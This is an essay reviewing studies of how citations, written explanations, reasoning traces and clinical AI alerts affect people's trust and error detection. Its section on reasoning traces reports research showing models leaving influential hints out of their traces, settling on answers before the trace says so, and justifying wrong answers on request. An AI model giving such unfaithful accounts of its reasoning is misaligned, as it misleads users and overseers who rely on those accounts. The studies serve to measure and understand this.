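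Opening fewer documents did not clearly make people more likely to accept errors. They followed wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. The differences were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the explanations referred to particular passages in the documents, which helped people know where to look. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

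After each claim, participants also reported the basis for their decision. They named the evidence for 67.8% of claims and the explanation for 51.8%. One group's "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the percentage, yet that group still named the explanation for 34% of claims. People's reports of using an explanation are therefore weak evidence that they learned anything new from it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants followed the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% when they did not. The evidence may have helped them catch errors, but the percentages combine right and wrong verdicts, so some of the verdicts they rejected may have been correct. Participants may also have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the verdict.

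People who read the evidence still relied on superficial signs of quality. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust. Some tried to guess how reliable a source was from its format, its language or the presence of statistics. One said that numbers from "respectable sources" usually persuaded them to agree with the AI's verdict, although nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable.

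Participants also had unusually good reasons to check. They were paid for a session of about half an hour in which their only task was to assess the AI's output, and they could read the short document excerpts next to the verdict. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question usually wants only the answer, and often has to follow a link to another website to check it.

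## Citations in AI answers that few people open

A chatbot that cites a web page gives its user something to check the answer against. The citation explains the answer by pointing to what supports it, but it doesn't always show where the answer came from. Some systems write an answer first and then look for matching pages, so the pages played no part in it. Their numbered links look the same as those of systems that retrieve pages first and write from them.

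A citation could give readers some reason to trust an AI answer even if they never open the source. Naming sources makes a writer's mistakes easier to catch, so careless writers have a reason not to name theirs. But this works only if somebody checks often enough, and if the writer loses something when a source turns out not to support the claim. A language model can attach a link to a false sentence as easily as to a true one, so the value of a link to readers who don't open it depends heavily on how often other people check the links they are given.

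### Real and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the chance to check an answer raises trust even when people don't use it. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when someone hovered over it. For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from a web search for the text of the answer. The other 87 saw addresses picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

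Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that real citations raised trust by 0.39 points. With random citations, trust was 0.27 points lower than with real ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none.

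Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They did not test the 0.13 increase directly, and it is small enough to be due to chance, given how much the ratings varied. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent. Some people probably give high ratings throughout, so all the estimates, including the main one, are less certain than they appear.

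The gap between real and random citations is also puzzling, because the two kinds looked identical until someone hovered over them. People did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). These checks could have lowered the average by 0.27 only if people had rated the checked answers nearly three points lower. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the gap probably has another cause, such as chance differences between the people in the two groups.

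Counting a hover as a check is also generous, since hovering showed people only the page's address. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five citation numbers take up more of the screen than one, so some of these hovers may have been accidental.

People who checked more tended to trust the answers less, as we would expect if trusting something means monitoring it less. When people checked answers with random citations, they trusted them no more than other people trusted answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). These results do not show whether checking lowered people's trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

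Ding and colleagues tested whether finding a bad citation lowered people's trust in the chatbot's later answers. They found no significant change after someone checked a random citation, but with so few checks, they could easily have missed a modest fall. If trust did stay the same, that is a bad sign under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, because these people had just seen evidence that the citations were worthless.

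### Faulty links in AI search

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and the comparison group saw the same text without them.

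References raised trust by 0.09 points. The sample was large enough that this effect is unlikely to be chance, but it is small and was significant for only three of the nine searches. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology.

Li and Aral also tested faulty references by making a second version of the answer for seven of the searches, in which one reference was broken, invalid or made up. They didn't alter the answers to the other two searches, on inflation and adult vaccines, because Google's references were already faulty. People trusted the answers just as much with a faulty reference as without one, and Li and Aral conclude that references create a "veneer of rigor".

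This is good evidence that people did not react to the quality of the links, but it doesn't show that faulty links made them believe false answers. The text was the same in both versions, so the answer was equally accurate whether or not the link worked. Li and Aral also replaced only one reference per answer, and a reader who found one dead link among several good ones could reasonably keep trusting the text.

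People with more trust in the AI answers spent less time on them but clicked more. The shorter times fit the idea that trust means less checking. The extra clicks seem to contradict it, but they were not necessarily checks, because Li and Aral also counted clicks in the groups that had no links to open.

### How often people click

Participants in these experiments knew that researchers wanted their opinion of the answers. Browsing records show what people do when nobody has asked for their opinion. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let researchers record their browsing during March 2025. They made about 69,000 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

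The true figure may be somewhat higher. Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary, and only if the user went there directly from the results page. It also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. Even if the real rate were five times as high, people would still have ignored the sources in 95% of visits.

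Some users who didn't open the citations may have checked the answer in other ways. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. That difference doesn't show how much the summaries themselves reduced clicking, because Google was more likely to provide a summary for long searches and for questions.

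People say they click much more often than this. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never.

These survey answers are hard to reconcile with a click rate of 1%, though the Reuters Institute describes them as broadly in line with web-tracking data. If a third of people clicked on sources for half of the AI answers they saw, and nobody else clicked, the overall rate would still be about 17%. Differences between countries and search engines could explain part of the gap. People may also misremember, or count clicks on ordinary search results. Nearly a fifth of all respondents could not say whether they had seen an AI answer in the past week, so many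 people evidently have trouble telling AI answers from ordinary results.

A later Reuters Institute survey asked about chatbots in 27 markets. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never get news from chatbots, so the rate among chatbot users must be higher.

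In the six-country survey, people who trusted AI answers were more likely to say they always or often clicked (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%). This is the opposite of what Ding and colleagues found for hovering. Many people may click to read more about something they already believe, or people who click may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. The Decoder reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, so many of the few clicks that Pew recorded were probably not meant as checks.

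### Votes for irrelevant citations

If people seldom open sources, they may prefer answers with more citations whether or not the sources support the text. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked for this in about 12,000 votes from the public. Visitors to their website typed in a request, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search and chose the better one. The researchers then estimated how features of the answers related to people's choices:

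log odds of preferring A to B = difference in the systems' strength + coefficient × difference in the feature

For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim next to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. People tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Between two equally strong systems, one with a lead of one standard deviation in supporting citations would be expected to win about 57.2% of the votes, compared with about 56.7% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. The number of contradicting citations had no significant association with people's choices.

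These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. The "irrelevant" category also included claims that differed only slightly from the source, and even a careful reader could miss the difference.

Users seemed to notice what kind of site an answer cited. They tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date on recent events. People can judge a source by its name without opening it.

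Researchers voting on scientific answers showed a different pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 votes for *SciArena* using much the same method. In the first phase, the voters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. The website later opened to the public.

| Coefficient | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
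|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The voters on scientific answers favoured supporting citations and marked answers down for bad ones, while the number of citations mattered little. But the two studies differ in how they classified bad citations. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so their negative result could come partly from contradictions.

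Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, along with 169 comparisons by experts with or working towards PhDs from another dataset, ResearchQA. They measured how varied an answer's citations were with a standard formula:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites the same paper four times scores 0. In the SciArena votes, an answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher when its diversity was one standard deviation higher, and 3.5 points lower when its number of citations was one standard deviation higher. This negative result for citation count does not necessarily conflict with Zhao and colleagues' small positive one, because Hou and colleagues adjusted for diversity. Among answers with equally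 varied sources, extra citations often repeat the same sources.

In ResearchQA, experts were also less likely to choose answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in such mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of being chosen. But a reader can notice a missing entry or repeated citations of the same paper without opening any source, so these results show that experts pay attention to citations, not that they check them. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can also judge citations lazily.

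Expertise is an obvious explanation for why researchers and the public voted differently. A researcher may recognise "Li et al. 2025" and know without looking it up that the paper is about something else. Most people asking about an unfamiliar subject lack that knowledge.

The two groups also had different tasks. A literature question is in effect about what published papers say, so a wrong citation is a wrong answer. Only about a fifth of the requests that Miroyan and colleagues collected were simple factual questions, and many others were for advice, analysis or creative writing. The researchers in SciArena's first phase had also been trained to evaluate answers. In *Show me the evidence*, members of the public opened the sources for most claims when their job was to assess the claims and the documents were one click away, so ordinary users can look at sources.

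The interface may also have mattered. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting that can sway votes, such as bold text and bullet points, and gave both systems the same 30 passages to write from. This left their voters with fewer superficial differences to judge by.

None of these studies varied expertise, task and interface separately, so the effect of each remains unknown. The task probably has a large effect on whether people look at a source, while expertise probably matters more for whether looking helps them. Researchers could test this by giving experts and the public the same scientific answers and asking half of each group to check the citations.

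### Answers with only one reader

Low rates of citation checking are more worrying for chatbot answers than for web pages. A few of a web page's many readers can check its citations for the rest, but a chatbot writes its answer for one person.

In designing their experiment, Li and Aral wanted to show participants how many other users had found an answer helpful, but decided that this would be unrealistic because every AI response is unique. Instead they displayed a made-up percentage for AI answers on the same topic. Even if other people could see a personal answer, they might be poor judges of it because only the person who wrote a request knows what they meant by it, as Miroyan and colleagues point out.

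Common searches are an intermediate case. Many people ask how often adults need vaccines, for example, and Li and Aral note that answers to the same query are much alike. One person's report of a bad citation could still help others who ask the same question.

A citation links an answer written for one user to a page that thousands of people may have read, some of whom may have found mistakes and had them corrected. The user benefits from their work only if the page supports what the chatbot wrote. Even a reliable page can be irrelevant to the answer, and its readers could not have checked for this because they never saw the answer.

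Scattered checks could still reveal how reliable a system is on average. If a chatbot gives a million answers and users check the sources of 1%, they check 10,000 answers. Suppose 5% of all answers have a citation that doesn't support them. A random sample of 10,000 would put the rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%. But users do not check at random, and the estimate would help others only if someone collected and published the results. Even then, it could help a user judge how far to trust the system in general, but not whether her own answer had a bad citation.

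Software could check each answer instead, but it would have to read the sources. Hou and colleagues asked four language models to choose between two ResearchQA answers without giving them access to the cited pages, then altered the references in one answer. Scrambled titles and wrong years lowered the models' preference for the altered answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the links so that titles led to the wrong pages, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was significant for just two models.

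Li and Aral tried showing people the result of a check, so they did not have to open anything. Statements with valid references were highlighted in green, and statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online were highlighted in orange. This lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than references had raised it. Some of that fall was probably justified, since people learned from the orange text about disagreements they would otherwise have had to look up. Trust fell less when answers contained both colours than when they contained only orange, which suggests that people paid some attention to what the colours meant.

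## Reasoning traces and written explanations from language models

Much of what a chatbot offers in support of an answer is its own writing, rather than a citation to someone else's. This writing comes in three forms. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer, often with false starts and corrections. A summary is a shortened version of the trace. A later explanation is what a model writes to justify an answer it already has.

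All three can read like an account of how the model reached its answer, but none of them has to be one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem for traces as two possible paths:

prompt → trace → answer

prompt → answer

If a model works out its answer in the reasoning trace, the trace is part of the computation. But a model can also get the answer directly from the prompt, in which case the trace is only plausible text that accompanies the answer. A summary of the trace has the same weakness and can also omit the step that mattered. An explanation written after the answer starts from that answer, so a model can write one for a wrong answer too. While preparing the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and it produced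 a justification for all 12.

### How often traces leave out what mattered

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions. The share of traces that mentioned an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. An earlier, similar test, which Young cites, found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on how traces are classified as mentioning the hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

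The answer users see may be less faithful than the trace. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Someone who read only the answer would usually not learn that a hint had influenced it.

Traces can also mislead readers about when a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models and found that they had often settled on an answer internally before the trace stated it, and that the trace then continued as if the question were still open. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem. A trace is therefore probably a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to how it solved an easy one.

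An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. A valid proof, for example, shows that a theorem is true however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as the user's opinion.

### Exam problems that people could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether reasoning traces and written explanations help people who cannot check an answer themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four wrongly.

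One group saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a later explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a later explanation with arguments for and against it. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the answer was right.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
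|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Later explanation, for only | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Later explanation, for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. Their figures support only part of this. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. About 60% of their judgements were correct, the same as in the two-sided group, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the rise for wrong answers was less than four points.

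The paper's measure of false trust leads to the same conclusion:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, every kind of explanation was better than none. The figure was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided later explanation and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. The figures for the trace and the summary fell in between.

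Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily move it by 10 points either way. The clearest result is that the odds of people accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided later explanation as with the two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Even for this result, a simpler comparison in the same paper does not rule out that the two explanations are equally good.

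Participants were justified in trusting an answer less when they found its trace unhelpful, but they gave that impression far too much weight. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it had not. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers were correct in the first case and 44% in the second.

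### Two-sided explanations for people who read neither side

A one-sided explanation supports the answer whether or not the answer is right, so a reader who can't spot the flaws has nothing to compare it with. A two-sided explanation also gives her the case against the answer. If that case describes a real mistake, it may look stronger than the case for the answer.

In the published example, the model correctly solves an integral. The case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result or getting a sign wrong, but doesn't show that the model made any of them. A careful reader might notice this and accept the answer. Someone who skips the text sees only the headings for the reasons for and against, which would be the same if the answer were wrong.

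Compared with people who saw only the answer, the two-sided group accepted 7.3 points more right answers and 7.3 points fewer wrong ones. The headings could not have caused this difference because they are the same for every answer. They might make a user more cautious in general, but that would lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. If the improvement was more than luck, it came from the arguments, and someone who read neither side would get none of it.

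### Contradictions and unopened sources

Kim and colleagues tested written explanations on 308 people, using easier material. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a made-up AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

When Theta's answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. In written comments, 28 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no explanation. They took a missing explanation as a sign that Theta was wrong, although in the experiment, whether Theta gave an explanation was unrelated to whether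 it was right.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that many people read closely enough to notice. But most people still accepted the wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. They add that contradictions might have little or no effect in longer or more technical explanations, where they would be harder to spot.

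Sources worked better than explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the answer right 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click, and 37.0% if they clicked. Unopened links therefore don't seem to have made people more gullible here, although those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with.

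### Length and the opening words

Longer explanations can make people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at spotting errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. One experiment used explanations of three lengths. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in it.

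People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, so the extra text raised their confidence without improving their judgement.

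People were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". The researchers had told the models which phrase to use, whatever the answer. But the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were informative, scoring between about 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

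Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. There, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find better ones. People who can look elsewhere would benefit more from knowing that an answer is doubtful.

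An opening phrase such as "I am not sure" can help a user who reads only the first few words of an answer. It can also pass Jacovi and colleagues' causal test for warranted trust. If a developer based the phrase on the model's confidence, and that confidence fell when the model got worse, the user would see the phrase more often and trust the answers less. A phrase that the model produces regardless of its confidence would not protect the user in this way.

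### Explanations only when trust is low

If explanations tend to make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, they might help most when people are too suspicious of the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

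Both low and high trust impaired the doctors' judgement. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When it was high, they accepted 26% of wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower.

Some participants saw an explanation only when their last trust rating was below 5. When their trust was that low, they rejected good advice 13% to 31% less often than people who never saw explanations, depending on the task and the AI. Showing an explanation every time did not produce similar gains and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. In another experiment, the researchers showed reasons why the AI might be wrong only to people whose trust was above 8, which reduced overreliance by 10%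 to 23%.

These results are good evidence that timing matters, but they don't show that an unread explanation helps. Participants had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could answer, which gave them time to read it. Chatbots also don't normally ask for a trust rating after every answer, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone.

### What people notice at a glance

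Someone who glances at an explanation can still see that it is long, well organised and fluent, but she would have to read and compare two numbers to find the mistake about Brazil. People who skim may therefore gain confidence from these features without noticing errors that should lower it. This would make fluent explanations riskier for them than for people who read the text.

None of these experiments directly tests whether explanations support trust among people who don't read them, because the explanations appeared on the screen and the researchers did not separate readers from non-readers. The experiments also do not show how often users of a chat product open the panel containing the model's reasoning. A long explanation might raise confidence because people read it and find more to agree with.

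Some results also suggest that an explanation's appearance alone is not enough to make people accept an answer. In the study of exam problems, people accepted 57.3% of answers with no explanation, 58.5% with the summary and 66.0% with the one-sided later explanation. Both texts had the same limit of about 250 words, so length is unlikely to explain the difference between them, though with so few participants it may be due to chance.

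Srinivasan and Thomason came closer to testing a sign of reasoning on its own. They displayed the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the prediction when people's trust was low, although the system did no extra reasoning. The message did not noticeably improve people's decisions or make them less likely to reject good advice. It may work differently on people who already trust the system, and such a short message is less impressive than a page of argument.

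A better test would give everyone the same answers and vary what they saw of the reasoning. One group would see nothing, a second would see a closed panel labelled with the time the model had spent, a third would see a blurred page of text, and a fourth would see a readable page. If the blurred page raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as the readable one did, the look of the explanation would be enough to persuade people.

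## Hospital alerts: what clinicians do with explanations

Participants in most of the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the questions they answered. Clinicians should benefit more from explanations, because they can recognize sound reasoning about a patient and can often check an AI system's conclusion at the bedside. But they are short of time, and other people depend on their judgement.

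In Ferrario and Loi's skin-lesion example, a doctor used an explanation to catch a mistake and protected a patient who never saw the explanation. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it in a similar way. It also describes a University of Michigan experiment that tested whether such review protects patients.

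### Heat maps and biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

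Clinicians first saw two cases without AI, and their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. They then saw six cases with AI predictions. In three cases the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map highlighting the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

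| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map (points) | Change with heat map (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased advice, an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even that gain may be due to chance, since the interval runs from a slightly larger loss to one reduced by more than half.

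The biased models' heat maps could have alerted clinicians to the bias. For the model that relied on age, the map highlighted the signs of age it had picked up in the X-ray, such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's version of *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

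Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map makes this hard because it shows where the model found something but not what it found. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model may be responding to bone density, that bone density is a sign of age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would spare her most of that work, but the experiment did not test explanations of this kind.

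Other studies of medical images also offer little evidence that heat maps help much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%). In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant.

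Some studies find larger benefits, but their designs can make an explanation look more useful than it is. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In those cases, even an uninformative explanation would have improved clinicians' accuracy if it made them more likely to agree with the AI.

If clinicians could reliably spot an AI system's mistakes, a clinician and an AI together should usually do better than either alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. But the pair outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone less often than expected.

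### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Jabbour and colleagues' results do not show whether clinicians misread the heat maps or paid them little attention. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 doctors with intensive care experience looked in a simulated hospital room. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a nurse played by one of the researchers.

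Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. The doctor first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses from a made-up AI system, along with four explanations:

- how much better the recommended treatment was than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- how changes in dose would affect the patient's predicted risk of death
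- the five pieces of patient data that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

The doctor could then change the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

The doctors noticed the unsafe advice. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. They looked at the explanations about three to six times as much as chance would predict, given how much of their view each one filled, but not clearly more when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes settled on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study.

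To see whether looking changed what doctors did, Nagendran and colleagues used a standard measure of influence:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. A doctor who first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. The researchers found no strong relationship between these scores and how often doctors looked, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

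The doctors were more likely to reject unsafe advice, but most of them probably didn't need an explanation to do so. They had just chosen a dose themselves, and the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme, so they could see the problem by comparing the two numbers. An explanation would be more useful for a dose that was wrong but looked reasonable, which the experiment didn't include.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether explanations can reveal errors. Each patient came with the same four explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have found a flaw that appeared only in the explanations of unsafe advice. The results show more about whether doctors turn to explanations when surprised than about whether reading one would help them.

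Doctors' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to which ones they looked at. They rated explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and the past cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the display of past cases more than any other explanation, relative to its size on the screen. It contained the most text, so they may have looked at it for longer because it took longer to read.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports similar results from a closely related simulation. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they did not stop all the unsafe ones, and they paid no more attention to explanations of unsafe advice than to explanations of safe advice. A few followed an unsafe recommendation after a colleague spoke in its favour. A person who passes on an AI system's advice can therefore make it more persuasive without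 improving it.

Researchers could learn more by tracking whether doctors go back to the patient's data after reading an explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues for this with chest X-rays, because reported trust and final diagnoses can't show whether someone looked at the image again. An explanation that leads a doctor to recheck the right part of an X-ray could be useful even if she hardly looks at the explanation itself.

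### Sepsis Watch: a warning by telephone

Doctors in the emergency department at Duke University Hospital received warnings from an AI system, Sepsis Watch, without seeing the system or any explanation. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by the system's developers, describes how they built it and introduced it at the hospital. The paper is an early account of a deep-learning model in routine care.

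Every hour, the model used a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance that the patient would soon develop sepsis. An iPad app listed patients with a risk above 60% and those who already met the criteria for sepsis. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checked the app regularly and phoned the emergency doctor about each patient listed. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient, and the nurse then used the app to track the treatment.

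The developers had a nurse relay the alerts by phone because an earlier alert system had failed. That system showed pop-up warnings directly to doctors and nurses, more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. A phone call is harder to ignore but takes more of everyone's time. According to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis during the pilot and another seven were at high risk. Phoning about every one would mean about 21 calls a day.

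Many of the calls were false alarms, since only about 20% of the patients the model rated as high risk later developed sepsis. A doctor therefore had good reason to ask why the system had flagged a particular patient.

The developers did not deliberately try to answer that question. Their model was a neural network whose reasoning users could not reliably follow. They also thought an explanation would matter less for sepsis than for many other conditions, because experts disagree about how to define sepsis and US rules encourage the same treatment whatever its cause. That is a good argument about how to treat sepsis after diagnosis, but a weaker one about the decision the doctor had to make on the phone, which was whether this patient had sepsis.

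Sendak and colleagues tried to give staff reasons to trust the system without explaining individual warnings. They trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with other ways of predicting sepsis. They presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. They also wrote a one-page sheet for staff, patterned on a drug label, which listed the model's test results and the situations in which nobody should use the model. They stated plainly on the sheet that the model did not explain its scores.

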